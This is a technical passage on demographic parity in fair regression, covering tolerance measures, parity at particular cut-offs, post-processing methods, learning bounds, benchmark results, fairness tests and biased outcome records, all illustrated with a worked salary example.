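If other people will apply cut-offs to a score, a tolerance on pass rates may be more useful than one in units of the prediction, because it can cover cut-offs that the designer does not know in advance. For every possible cut-off, Agarwal and colleagues require the share of each group at or above it to be within ε of the share in the whole population. This is the same as requiring the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each group's distribution of scores and the population's to be at most ε.

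In the salary example, the pass rates of the two groups differ most at a cut-off of 46.2, by 42.9 percentage points. Group A makes up 70% of the population, so the population's pass rate differs from group B's by 0.7 × 42.9 = 30 points and from group A's by 0.3 × 42.9 = 12.9 points. A tolerance of 10 points between each group's pass rate and the population's therefore limits the difference between the groups to 10/0.7 = 14.3 points.

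This limit can also be stated in terms of ranks. The prediction at any rank in group B must be at least as high as the prediction at the rank 14.3 percentage points lower in group A, so B's median must be at least A's 35.7th percentile. The limit sets no floor for the lowest 14.3% of group B and no ceiling for the highest 14.3% of group A. It also caps the difference in pass rates but not their ratio, so rates of 15% and 1% would meet it.

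Chzhen and Schreuder object that this measure ignores the size of the predictions. Doubling every predicted salary doubles the pay gap and quadruples their own measure, but leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance unchanged. The objection is sound if the prediction is an amount of money. If the prediction only determines who passes a cut-off, its units are irrelevant and ignoring them is an advantage. Wasserstein distance can then mislead, because it can be small even if pass rates differ greatly at one cut-off.

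Chzhen and Schreuder prove that if the predictions have a bounded density, low unfairness on their measure, U, also limits the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The limit is very loose because it depends on the fourth root of U. In the salary example with α = 0.01, it is about 1.3, which is no restriction because the quantity it limits cannot exceed 1 for two groups. The actual largest difference in pass rates is about 4 percentage points. Chzhen and Schreuder know of no simple formula, like the one for α, for the accuracy lost under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov tolerance.

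Agarwal and colleagues intend their method to be used to trace the trade-off between error and tolerance on a particular dataset. They advise analysts to examine any steep part of the curve, because it may indicate a problem with the data. In that case, it may make more sense to collect better features or less biased records than to loosen the tolerance.

### Parity at chosen cut-offs or quantiles

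If the designer knows which cut-offs or summary statistics matter, parity can apply to those alone. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from existing rules and audits. Pay-reporting rules in the EU and the UK use medians and quartiles, and US lending audits compare approval rates at lenders' cut-offs.

Suppose an employer in the salary example selects everyone with a prediction above 50 and wants equal selection rates. The most accurate predictor that achieves this lowers group A's predictions between 50 and 54.3 to 50 and raises group B's predictions between 43.4 and 50 to just above 50. All other predictions stay the same, and 33.4% of each group is selected. The two boundaries follow from Charpentier and colleagues' formula, which weights each person's squared error by group share and adds a penalty for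 not being selected. The penalty is positive in B and equally large but negative in A, so changing a prediction at the boundary adds the same weighted squared error in both groups: 0.7 × 4.3² = 0.3 × 6.56² = 12.9.

This adds 1.84 to the mean squared error, about as much as α = 1/2 does, but α = 1/2 leaves a pass-rate ratio of 0.37 at the same cut-off. If only selection at 50 matters, pass rates can be made exactly equal there with 8% of the increase in error that full parity causes.

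The equality does not extend to other cut-offs. The ratio is 0.25 at a cut-off of 51 and 0.62 at 49. The adjustment also distorts the scores near 50. An applicant in group B with a predicted salary of 43 keeps it, while one with 44 moves up to 50, and 17% of group A gets a prediction of exactly 50. Charpentier and colleagues warn of such effects near cut-offs and add that a badly chosen target can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution. They recommend publishing the chosen targets, testing alternatives and reporting other measures.

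Requiring parity only at the median loses similarly little accuracy and is much easier to satisfy with small changes to the predictions. If the employer picks the common median that loses the least accuracy, 45.8, the loss is 1.63. This only requires lowering predictions just below the median in group A and raising those just above the median in group B. The average predictions still differ by 8.8, compared with 10 before. If the employer instead prescribes group A's median, 50, for both groups, only group B's predictions change and the loss rises to 4.6. Equalizing the means loses 21.0 because a mean depends on everyone's value, while a median depends only on how many people fall on either side of it. Adding more quantiles or cut-offs leaves less room for such small adjustments, and the requirement approaches full parity as their number grows.

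### Parity in one tail

Parity at every cut-off above a threshold is a middle option between parity at a single cut-off and parity across the whole distribution. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* gives the examples of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients need intensive monitoring and a housing agency that ranks applicants for subsidised homes. In both cases, the scores of people far below the threshold do not affect the decision.

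The best predictor splits people at a rank p. Everyone above p receives the weighted average of the groups' values at their rank, as under full parity, or the threshold, whichever is higher. Everyone else receives their regression-function value or the threshold, whichever is lower. The designer can fix p, which sets the share of people above the threshold, or choose p to minimise the error.

With a threshold of 50 in the salary example, the best p is 0.73, so 27% of each group ends up above 50. The accuracy loss is 10.8, about half the loss under full parity. Requiring exactly 20% of each group to be above the threshold raises the loss to 11.4. If the employer wants half of each group above 50, some people whose weighted average is below 50 must receive a prediction just above it. No predictor is then the best, because there is no smallest number above 50.

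The adjustment splits the distributions at p. In group B, nobody has a prediction between 44.9 and 52.8, so two people on either side of rank 0.73 have predictions at least 7.9 apart, even if their CVs are almost equally good. In group A, 23% of people have a prediction of exactly 50.

The table compares the requirements in the salary example. The last three columns give group B's pass rate divided by group A's at three cut-offs.

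| Requirement | Increase in error | Cut-off 40 | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Equal medians | 1.63 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Equal pass rates at 50 | 1.84 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Half the unfairness (α = 1/2) | 1.87 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Half the W2 distance (α = 1/4) | 5.46 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Parity above 50 | 10.8 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal means | 21.0 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
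| Full parity | 21.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equalizing the group means loses almost as much accuracy as full parity, yet group B still passes the cut-off of 60 only about half as often as group A, because its predictions are less spread out. For an employer who selects only from the top, parity above 50 loses half as much accuracy and removes that difference. Equal medians would not help this employer, because they leave the pass rates at all three cut-offs unchanged. Parity above 50 does nothing for people near the bottom, so it would be a poor choice for a score that also determines who is turned away at 40.

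## Learning a fair predictor from limited data

The formulas for the best fair predictor g* use the exact regression function f* and its distribution in each group. An employer has only a sample of records and must estimate both. The learned predictor ĝ is less accurate than f* for two reasons. Parity makes even g* differ from f*, and estimation error makes ĝ differ from g*. More data reduces only the estimation error.

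If ĝ depends only on a person's true within-group rank, the two losses add up exactly:

E[(f* − ĝ)²] = cost of parity + E[(g* − ĝ)²].

There is no cross term because g* is the average of f* among the people at each rank. In the salary example, predictions that are 2 too high for everyone add 4 to the accuracy cost of 21.84. Enough data would remove the 4 but not the 21.84. If ĝ also puts some people at the wrong rank, this split is only approximate. Limited data makes parity approximate too, because the employer has to estimate the ranks that make predictions comparable across groups.

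### Turning any regressor into a nearly fair one

In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues published the barycentre formula with a method based on it. The method uses post-processing, which changes a trained model's outputs but not the model itself.

1. Fit any regressor f̂ to labelled records, which contain features, group and outcome.
2. Take separate unlabelled records, which contain features and group but no outcome. Divide each group's records into a "rank half" and a "quantile half".
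3. Apply f̂ to every unlabelled record, add a tiny random number to each result to break ties, and sort each half.
4. For a new person, calculate f̂ and add a tiny random number. The estimated rank is the share of values in the rank half of the person's own group that are no higher.
5. Find the value at that rank in every group's quantile half, and average these values using the groups' estimated shares.

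Only the first step uses outcomes, because ranks and quantiles depend only on f̂ and the distribution of features in each group. The unlabelled records should be separate from the training records because a regressor often overfits the records it was trained on, so its predictions for them are distributed differently from its predictions for new people.

Suppose each half contains five people per group, with these invented predictions:

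| Group | Rank half | Quantile half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38, 45, 51, 56, 64 | 36, 44, 49, 57, 62 |
| B | 29, 35, 41, 46, 52 | 31, 34, 40, 47, 50 |

A new applicant from group B has a predicted salary of 48. Four of the five values in B's rank half are lower, so the estimated rank is 0.8. The fourth-lowest values in the quantile halves are 57 for A and 47 for B, so the fair prediction is 0.7 × 57 + 0.3 × 47 = 54.0. An applicant from group A with a predicted salary of 60 also exceeds four of the five values in A's rank half and gets 54.0. With full knowledge of the distributions, both applicants would get 56.4.

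Five values per half allow only five different fair predictions:

| Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|
| below 45 | below 35 | 34.5 |
| 45 to 51 | 35 to 41 | 41.0 |
| 51 to 56 | 41 to 46 | 46.3 |
| 56 to 64 | 46 to 52 | 54.0 |
| above 64 | above 52 | 58.4 |

If f̂ equals the regression function of the salary example, the fair predictor gives 27.4% of group A and 22.7% of group B a prediction of at least 54. This gap of 4.8 percentage points is its largest at any cut-off, compared with 42.9 points for the regression function. This sample happens to give a small gap. With five random people per group in the half of the sample used to compute ranks, the gap between the shares above the middle value averages 22 points.

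### What the parity guarantee covers

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected gap between two groups' cumulative distributions, at the cut-off where it is largest, is at most

6/√(N+1),

where N is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller group, counting both halves. With N = 10,000, the limit is about 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of 1 point takes about 360,000 records per group, and with 35 or fewer the limit is at least 1, which any predictor meets. The limit is also loose. For two equally large samples, the average gap is about 1.74/√N, which is 0.017 for N = 10,000.

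The guarantee holds for any distribution of the data and any regressor, however inaccurate. In every group, if a new person and the people in the rank half come from the same population and there are no ties, the new person is equally likely to land in any position among them, whatever f̂ calculates.

A guarantee this general can't ensure accuracy. Suppose f̂ assigns members of group B random numbers with the right distribution, which has mean 40 and standard deviation 8. Their ranks are then random, so each member receives a random draw from the barycentre. Parity holds, but the mean squared distance from f* in group B is 201, compared with 51 for the best fair predictor and 113 if everyone in B received 47.

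Chzhen and Schreuder change the rank calculation so that the two groups' distributions are exactly equal on average over all possible samples. If four of five people are below a new applicant, their method draws the rank at random between 4/6 and 5/6 instead of setting it to 0.8. In the toy sample, the applicant from B then gets 54.0 with probability 80% and 58.4 with probability 20%. Equality on average doesn't guarantee that the predictor learned from any one sample is fair, because a method that favours group A in half of all samples and group B in the other half could also satisfy it. An employer has only one sample, and the gap for that sample still depends on how many records it contains.

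Guaranteeing accuracy requires stronger conditions. Chzhen and colleagues assume that f̂ is rarely far from f* for any person, and that the density of f* in each group lies between two positive constants. Under these assumptions, they show that the average absolute distance between ĝ and g* is at most a constant times the largest of three errors: the error of f̂, an error of about 1/√N_s from estimating each group's distribution with N_s records, and the error in the estimated group shares.

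The lower limit on the density rules out normal distributions, whose tails become arbitrarily thin. The limit reflects the difficulty of estimating quantiles where few people have nearby values. With 5,000 people in group A's quantile half, the standard error of the estimated salary is about 0.18 at the median, 0.41 at rank 0.98 and 1.3 at rank 0.999. Chzhen and colleagues nevertheless believe that the lower limit could be removed from the proof, and their method worked well on data that probably violate it.

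### A limit on every learning method

No learning method can avoid the loss of accuracy that parity requires. Chzhen and Schreuder make this precise for methods that, with high probability, keep at most a share α of the regression function's unfairness U(f*). This unfairness equals the accuracy lost under exact parity.

Let δ_n be the smallest error that a method with no fairness requirement can guarantee from n records for a given type of problem. Any method that meets the requirement for every problem of this type must, for some of them, have a substantial chance of ending up at a mean squared distance from f* of at least the larger of

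δ_n and (1 − √α)² · U(f*).

The proof combines two facts. Methods that meet a fairness requirement are a subset of all methods, so they can't do better than δ_n. The second term is the error that the requirement adds even when the designer knows the whole population.

For one model, Chzhen and Schreuder also find a method that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. The outcome is a linear function of d features, plus an offset for each of M groups, plus noise with variance σ². The features are normal with the same distribution in every group. U(f*) is then the variance of the offsets across the population, and the best achievable error is of the order of the larger of

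σ²(d + M)/n and (1 − √α)² · U(f*).

In the first term, d + M is the number of unknown slopes and offsets. Suppose the noise variance is 64, there are 20 features, and two groups with shares of 70% and 30% have offsets 10 apart. Then U(f*) is 21 and the first term is 1,408/n. If we ignore the constants, the error from exact parity is larger than the learning error once n exceeds about 67. For α = 1/2, the second term is only 1.8, so it is larger than the learning error only once n exceeds about 780.

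These sample sizes are only indicative, because the proven upper and lower bounds on the learning error differ by a factor of about 49,000 at α = 0. The bounds establish how the error shrinks with n, but not how large it is.

The method fits an ordinary linear regression and shrinks the estimated offsets towards their average. Shrinking them by a factor of exactly √α would be right if the offsets were known, but in simulations with 500 people it exceeded the permitted unfairness in almost half of the runs. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore aim for a share smaller than α, with a margin that depends on the sample size and the noise. This adjustment met the limit consistently but had a larger error.

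The simulations also compared five groups of 100 people with groups of 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250. The average error was almost the same, as the formula predicts, because it contains only the total n. However, the offset for the group of 5 has a mean squared error of about σ²/5, which is 50 times that of the largest group. Because the group is 1% of the population, this adds only σ²/500 to the average, the same as every other group.

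### When the features work differently in each group

The offset model assumes that another year of experience raises pay equally in every group. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, allow each group to have its own slopes and its own average features. The learner then has to estimate d slopes for each of M groups, and the best achievable error is proportional to

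dM/n.

With 20 features and ten groups, dM is 200, while d + M is 30.

This error is the mean squared distance from the best fair predictor g*. The distance from f* would also include the error due to parity, which doesn't depend on n and would hide how quickly a method learns. The distance from g* shrinks to zero as n grows if the method works. Fukuchi and Sakuma point out that the two rates aren't directly comparable because of this benchmark. An error of 0.1 in their sense is in addition to any error due to parity.

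They also require only that the W2 distance between the groups' predictions shrink to zero as n grows, at a rate of up to 1/√n, rather than exact parity from a finite sample. A learner who doesn't know how the features are distributed in each group could guarantee exact parity only by predicting the same number for everyone. The offset model avoids this problem because it assumes that the features have the same distribution in every group. Any linear function of the features is then fair once all groups receive the same offset, even if the estimated slopes are wrong.

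The full rate also includes a factor B², which grows when the features predict outcomes much better in some groups than in others. The best fair predictor in this model keeps the relative weights of the features within each group and rescales every group's slopes to a common length. If two equally large groups have slopes of length 1 and 0.1, the common length is 0.55. Rescaling multiplies the second group's slopes, and the errors in estimating them, by 5.5. B² is at least 15.3 in this case, compared with 1 if both lengths are 1.

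Differences in the groups' average outcomes or average features have no such effect on the lower limit. Parity may therefore take little data to learn when groups differ only in their averages, even though that is when it reduces accuracy the most. The theorem requires the smallest group to contain, on average, at least 36 records per feature. With 20 features that is 720 records, and if the group is 1% of the population, the whole sample needs 72,000.

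### Fair regression as ordinary regression plus a curve

The results above assume linear models with normal features. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* extends the argument to any type of regression whose best learning rate is known, including regression with deep neural networks. The method fits the best ordinary regressor on half of each group's labelled records, then uses the predictions for the other half to estimate the transport maps, the curves that move each group's values onto the barycentre.

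The mean squared distance from g* has a lower limit, the error of the best ordinary regression that learns a single group from all n records. It has an upper limit, up to a constant, of

L² · (weighted average of the groups' ordinary regression errors) + (error of estimating the maps).

If the first term is larger and each group's sample is roughly proportional to its weight, the two limits shrink at the same rate. Post-processing an optimal ordinary regressor then gives an optimal fair one, in the sense that no other method has a faster worst-case rate. The theorem has several conditions:

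- Outcomes are bounded, and f* has a density in each group.
- Nothing known in advance distinguishes one group from another or links the distribution of outcomes to that of features. Any weighted average of two possible regression functions is also a possible regression function.
- The slope of each transport map lies between 1/L and L. In the salary example, the slopes are 0.94 and 1.175. With regression-function values ten times as spread out in one group as in another equally large group, one slope is 5.5 and L² is at least 30.
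- The variance of any smooth function of f* is at most a constant times its average squared slope. Values that fall into separate clusters with empty space between them violate this.

The first term is often larger because f* depends on many features, while a transport map depends on a single number. Suppose f* depends on ten features and we know only that its slope is bounded. The best guaranteed squared error then shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. For a map of the same smoothness, the error shrinks about as n^(−2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much. In linear regression with few features, the ordinary error shrinks as 1/n, faster than the map term. The upper and lower bounds then no longer match, so the theorem doesn't settle how fast the error of a fair predictor can shrink.

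The paper lists two improvements on the 2020 analysis. It requires only a small average squared error from the regressor, and it drops the restrictions on the density, which is a real gain. It also says that the 2020 analysis can't show a rate faster than n^(−1/2). That comparison is misleading because the 2020 limit applies to the average absolute distance and the new one to the squared distance. An absolute distance of 1/√n corresponds to a squared distance of 1/n.

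The new method is harder to run than the sorting method. Its maps must together make the barycentre equal the weighted average of the groups' values at every rank, and finding the best maps that do so may be difficult. A penalty for violating this condition is more practical, but its effect on the learning rate is an open question.

### Learning without group membership at prediction time

The best fair blind predictor has no general formula, so a learner has to search for it. Restricting predictions to a fixed grid can make the search manageable, because parity then only requires every group to receive each grid value at the same rate. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues developed such a method in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration* (2020), mainly for group-aware predictors. A finer grid loses less accuracy through rounding but makes parity harder to achieve with limited data.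 To balance the two, they choose a grid of 21 values for 10,000 unlabelled records.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan adapted the grid to blind prediction in 2024. Labelled records that include S first serve to fit two models, an estimate of η(x) and a classifier that estimates P(S=s | x). The method then gives each grid value y a score for a person with features x:

−(η(x) − y)² + Σ c(y,s) · (1 − P(S=s | x)/p_s), with the sum running over all groups s.

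The method picks a grid value at random, strongly favoring those with the highest scores. At the start every c(y,s) is zero, so people mostly receive the grid value closest to η(x). These predictions are accurate but unfair. If group s receives y too often, the method changes c(y,s) to lower the score of y for people who probably belong to s. For two groups, the correction to the score is proportional to Δ(x), which measures how strongly a CV points to one group.

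Each adjustment uses only the features of one record, not its group or outcome, so the method can process a stream of records without storing them. If η and the classifier are exact, the excess error and the violation of parity both shrink roughly as 1/√T after T records. The optimiser must reach a small gradient, not just a nearly minimal value of the function it minimises, because the gradient measures the remaining violation of parity.

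The method can also accept a tolerance for each grid value, but these tolerances add up. If there are 201 grid values and a group's share at each may differ from the population's by 0.001, the group's pass rate at some cut-off can differ from the population's by 10 percentage points.

### Missing group labels and small groups

Group-aware post-processing achieves parity even with a poor regressor because it only has to count people within known groups. The same is true of the 2020 grid method, whose limit on the parity violation depends only on the unlabelled data. The blind method has no group labels and relies on the classifier's probabilities instead. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan prove a limit on its parity violation that includes the classifier's error as a separate term. More unlabelled records don't reduce this term, so a designer with a million CVs and an inaccurate classifier may still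 produce an unfair predictor.

The group-aware method therefore needs S in the unlabelled records and for every new person, while the blind method needs it only in the records that train the classifier. If no records contain S, neither method works as designed, and nobody can measure the gap between the groups. Guessed groups are a poor substitute because the group-aware rule generally misses parity when applied to guesses, and the blind method's classifier learns to predict the guess rather than S.

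Small groups are a problem in both settings. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 unlabelled records, N is 100 and the group-aware guarantee allows an expected gap of up to 0.6. The actual gap would typically be over 0.1. An employer can reduce it by collecting more CVs from this group alone, since the method takes a separate sample from each group and these samples don't need outcomes. The group shares must still be estimated from a representative sample. The extra CVs don't improve f̂, though, because they have no outcomes. If few members of the group have recorded outcomes, their ranks may be close to random, and the predictor can be fair but useless for them.

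For the blind method, the number of unlabelled records needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

Σ (1 − p_s)/p_s.

This sum is 2 for two equally large groups and 99 for a 99:1 split, so the uneven population needs about 50 times as many records. The classifier also has to be more precise, because its probability is divided by p_s in the score. An error of 0.01 in that probability changes the term in brackets by 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population and by 1 for a group that makes up 1%.

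## Costs measured on real data, and what biased records do to the measurement

Nobody knows the regression function for real data, so researchers measure how much parity increases error by comparing a fair model with an unconstrained one on records that neither used in training. The increase ranges from about 2% for incomes in California to 65% for crime rates in US communities, but parity does not explain all of the differences.

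### Income in California

Wang and colleagues used the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey to study 207,019 adults in California with an income. They predicted the logarithm of income from nine characteristics, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and compared White with non-White adults. They trained the model on 40% of the records, calculated ranks and adjusted predictions on another 30%, and measured the error on the rest.

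The unconstrained model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income among the test records (R² = 0.582). Enforcing exact parity on the calibration records lowered R² by 0.0078 and raised the mean squared error by 1.9%. It also reduced the W2 distance between the groups' predictions on the test records, originally 0.190, by more than 90%.

A distance of 0.19 in log income means that predicted incomes typically differ by about 21% between people at the same rank in their respective groups. That gap is not small, but the parity adjustment moves predictions by a mean squared distance of only p_A p_B W2², which is at most 0.25 × 0.19² = 0.009. Other sources of variation in log income are far larger.

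When Wang and colleagues allowed 48% of the original distance to remain, they recovered 61% of the lost R². The theory for a known population predicts 73%. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating ranks. Converting each prediction to an estimated rank and back lowered R² by about 0.0008, a tenth of the total measured loss, even when the tolerance was so loose that the groups' distributions hardly changed. Excluding the loss from this conversion, the recovered share is about 69%.

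They also compared White, Black and Asian adults. Parity lowered R² by 0.0099, and the largest W2 distance between any two groups fell from 0.279 to 0.082. The largest distance was always between Black and Asian adults, so an auditor who compared each group only with the White majority, about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it.

These figures come from a single random split of the data, so they have no error bars. The model treated the numerical codes for occupation and birthplace as quantities, which may have made it less accurate. It did not use race as an input, but the adjustment did. The experiment therefore compares a group-aware fair predictor with a group-blind baseline, and the result is not exactly the accuracy lost to parity for either kind of predictor.

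### Crime rates, health and simulated data

Feng and colleagues tested loss functions other than squared error over 100 random splits of the data. They predicted three percentiles of the violent crime rate in 1,994 US communities, with the predominant race of the community as the protected attribute. Their method kept the gap between groups small and had a lower loss than an earlier method that looks for the fair function closest to the unconstrained prediction. They also predicted how many daily activities 12,766 older Americans needed help with, with marital status as the protected attribute, and again reported a good balance of accuracy and parity. In both studies they estimated the ranks on the same records that they used to train the model, although their theory assumes separate records.

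Feng and colleagues simulated two equally large groups that differ only by an offset in the outcome, 1 in one version and 5 in the other, with a noise variance of about 93.5. Parity would add 0.25 to the mean squared error in the first version and 6.25 in the second, or 0.3% and 6.7% of the noise variance. They used a loss that is less sensitive to outliers than squared error, and also found that accuracy fell more with the larger offset.

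Charpentier and colleagues used the same crime data to compare parity at a few cut-offs with full parity. Parity at a few cut-offs reduced the gaps near those cut-offs and usually changed the predictions less. However, they measured distance from the unconstrained model's predictions rather than error in predicting crime. The unconstrained model is at distance zero by definition, so this measure can never show parity improving accuracy, even if the unconstrained model is poor.

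Full parity greatly increases error in their simulated data. The average outcomes of two equally common groups differ by 31.7, so parity adds at least 0.25 × 31.7², or about 251, to the mean squared error. That is at least ten times the noise variance, which is at most 25. The simulation was built to make the trade-off visible, so it is weak evidence of how much error parity would add on ordinary data.

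### Earlier benchmarks

The experiments published with the barycentre formula in 2020 used five datasets. The table shows the results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each figure is an average over 30 random splits of the data into 70% training and 30% test records. The gap is the largest difference between the groups' pass rates at any cut-off.

| Outcome | Protected attribute | Error without parity | Error with parity | Increase | Gap before | Gap after |
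|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime rate | race | 0.020 | 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | race | 0.046 | 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Young people's grades | race | 0.055 | 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | gender | 3.59 | 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| University grades | gender | 1.31 | 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

For the crime data, the theory explains almost the whole increase in error. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.35 in 970 communities and 0.13 in the other 1,024. This gap in means alone implies an increase of at least 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012, and the measured increase is 0.013.

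Parity can explain only a small part of the measured 0.018 increase in error for the law students. If the predictions are roughly normal with equal spreads, a gap of 0.11 in pass rates corresponds to a difference in means of 0.28 standard deviations. Parity then adds at most 0.25 × 0.28² = 0.019 times the variance of the predictions. The grades lie between 0 and 1, so that variance cannot exceed 0.25 and parity adds less than 0.005. Some of the rest may come from the choice of model settings, since the experimenters took the setting with the smallest gap among those with an error within 10% of the best.

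The remaining gaps in the last two rows are also implausibly small for new people. The Portuguese dataset has 649 pupils, so its test sets contain about 195. Even a perfectly fair predictor would, by chance, show an average gap of about 0.12 between the two groups in a test set of that size, and about 0.045 in the university data. The published values, 0.02 and 0.01, would make sense if the ranks had somehow been calculated using the test records, but they are not credible estimates of the gap among future applicants.

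The choice of model can affect error as much as parity does. On the crime data, a linear model without parity has an error of 0.033, the same as the fair random forest. A researcher who compared these two models would conclude that parity does not increase error.

In 2017, Berk and colleagues calculated a "price of fairness", the error under a fairness requirement divided by the error without it. Among their six datasets, it stayed low for predictions of violent reoffending and sentence length, and rose steadily for crime rates and for passing the bar exam. They mainly concluded that the trade-off varies too much between datasets to allow general rules. Their ratios don't measure how statistical parity affects accuracy, because they penalised a different kind of unfairness.

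Even results on the same dataset are hard to compare, because papers group the communities differently. Berk and colleagues' minority group contains 227 of the 1,994 communities, Charpentier and colleagues divide them into groups of 962 and 1,032, and Feng and colleagues use four racial categories. With the same W2 distance between two groups, the accuracy loss for a minority of 227 would be 40% of the loss for an equal split, because p_A p_B falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

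### Small costs and apparent gains

For two groups and a group-aware predictor, parity raises the mean squared error by the fraction

p_A p_B W2² / (noise variance).

A dataset therefore shows a small relative cost if the gap is narrow, one group is small or the outcome is hard to predict. Only a narrow gap means that parity changes little for the people concerned. If one group is small, large changes for its members have little effect on the average, and if the outcome is noisy, the same change in predictions is a smaller share of a larger error.

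Limited data can make a fair model more accurate than an unconstrained one. Suppose two equally large groups have average outcomes that differ by 2, the noise variance is 64, and no features are available. The best predictor gives each group its own average. The best fair predictor gives everyone the overall average, which adds 1 to the mean squared error. If these averages must be estimated from 20 records per group, estimation adds 64/20 = 3.2 to the error of the unconstrained predictor but only 64/40 = 1.6 to that of the fair predictor, whose total excess error is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The measured cost of parity is then 2.6 − 3.2 = −0.6, although the true cost is 1. With 2,000 records per group, the measured cost is 0.98.

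Parity works here as regularisation, restricting the model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. A designer who cares only about accuracy could get the same benefit without parity by shrinking the group averages part of the way towards each other. Berk and colleagues saw a related effect when they chose the strength of an ordinary regularisation penalty by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the training data. The chosen penalty grew with the weight on fairness and was usually larger for separate group models than for a single model. On new data, separate models barely improved the trade-off and sometimes made it worse, although in theory they can only improve it.

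### What a tester should compute

A fair comparison requires tuning the unconstrained model as carefully as the parity-constrained one. The analyst should then report both models' error on new records, overall and for each group, with the variation over repeated splits. It also helps to estimate p_A p_B W2² from the unconstrained predictions. If the measured increase in error is much larger than this estimate, as it was for the law students, the method is losing more accuracy than parity requires.

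The analyst also has to measure the remaining gap on new records, because group distributions can differ there even when they match almost exactly on the calibration records, as in the three-group income study. Both the pass-rate gap and a Wasserstein distance are worth reporting, since either can be small while the other is large.

Some gap always appears by chance, so the analyst needs a statistical test. For full parity, the analyst can use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among the test records many times and recalculates the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A non-significant result does not establish parity. With 100 people in each group, the pass-rate gap has to reach about 0.19 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a true gap of 0.10. With 10,000 in each group, the threshold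 is about 0.02.

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, propose a different test. They calculate the smallest mean squared change to people's features and outcomes that would make the model satisfy the fairness condition, without moving anyone to another group, and compare it with the values that chance would produce. The condition can be equal average predictions or equal average errors, so this is not a test of full parity, despite the word "Wasserstein". When the condition is equal average predictions, the statistic is zero whenever the groups' averages are equal, however different their distributions.

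For a linear model and equal average predictions, their formula simplifies to

p_A p_B · (gap in average predictions)² / (squared length of the slopes).

The numerator is the cost of requiring equal means, and the denominator converts it from units of the prediction into units of the features. In simulations with this kind of model, the new test detected real gaps more often than a permutation test once the sample exceeded 90 people, although the permutation test did slightly better when the gap was small. The new test also raised fewer false alarms in almost every setting.

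The shortcut for linear models uses the average squared prediction to calculate how large the statistic would be by chance, whereas the general theorem uses the variance. These two quantities are equal only if the predictions average zero. For predicted salaries that average 47, with the spreads of the salary example, the shortcut overstates the chance variation about 30-fold, so a gap would have to be 5.5 times as large to count as significant. Subtracting the overall mean from the predictions first avoids the problem.

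Li and colleagues also tested models that predict the final grades of Portuguese pupils without using gender. For mathematics, a linear model's average prediction was 0.09 lower for girls than for boys, with a p-value of 0.71. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. For Portuguese, the average prediction was 0.38 higher for girls, with a p-value of 0.02. Another model for Portuguese had a gap of only 0.07 but a p-value of 0.01. A p-value depends on the spread of the predictions as well as the gap, so it is a poor measure of how unfair a model is.

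### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these costs are measured as if the recorded outcome were the truth. Suppose an employer wants to predict the value of each applicant's work but has only past salaries to learn from. In the salary example, the records average 50 in group A and 40 in group B. If past discrimination lowered every recorded salary in group B by 10, the true values average 50 in both groups.

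On the records, the unconstrained predictor has a mean squared error of 64 and the best fair predictor has 85.84. On the true values, the unconstrained predictor is 10 too low for everyone in group B, so its error is 64 + 0.3 × 100 = 94. The fair predictor, which learned from the same records, has an error of 73.84. Its error is therefore 21.84 higher than the unconstrained predictor's on the records but 20.16 lower on the true values.

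If the records understate group B's values by a constant c, the fair predictor's advantage on the true values is

2 p_A p_B · c · (average recorded gap) − p_A p_B W2²,

which is 4.2c − 21.84 in this example. The second term is the ordinary cost of parity. The first appears because parity raises predictions in group B, the direction in which the records are wrong. The fair predictor is more accurate if c exceeds 5.2. If the groups' recorded distributions differ only by a shift, the threshold is exactly half the recorded gap.

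| Understatement of group B's values | True average in B | Unconstrained error on true values | Fair predictor's error on true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (records too high) | 35 | 71.5 | 114.3 |
| 0 | 40 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 5.2 | 45.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 48 | 83.2 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 94 | 73.8 |

Even when the true averages are equal, enforcing parity does not correct the bias in the records. In the last row, the fair predictions average 47 instead of 50, because parity splits the recorded gap between the groups according to their sizes. This adds 9 to the error on the true values. Leaving group A's predictions alone and giving group B the same distribution would also satisfy parity. Its error would be 95.2 on the records, which is higher than the last row's fair predictor, but only 65.2 on the true values, which is lower.

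Every row of the table has the same records, so an employer cannot tell from them whether c is 0 or 10, no matter how many there are.

### Is the trade-off real?

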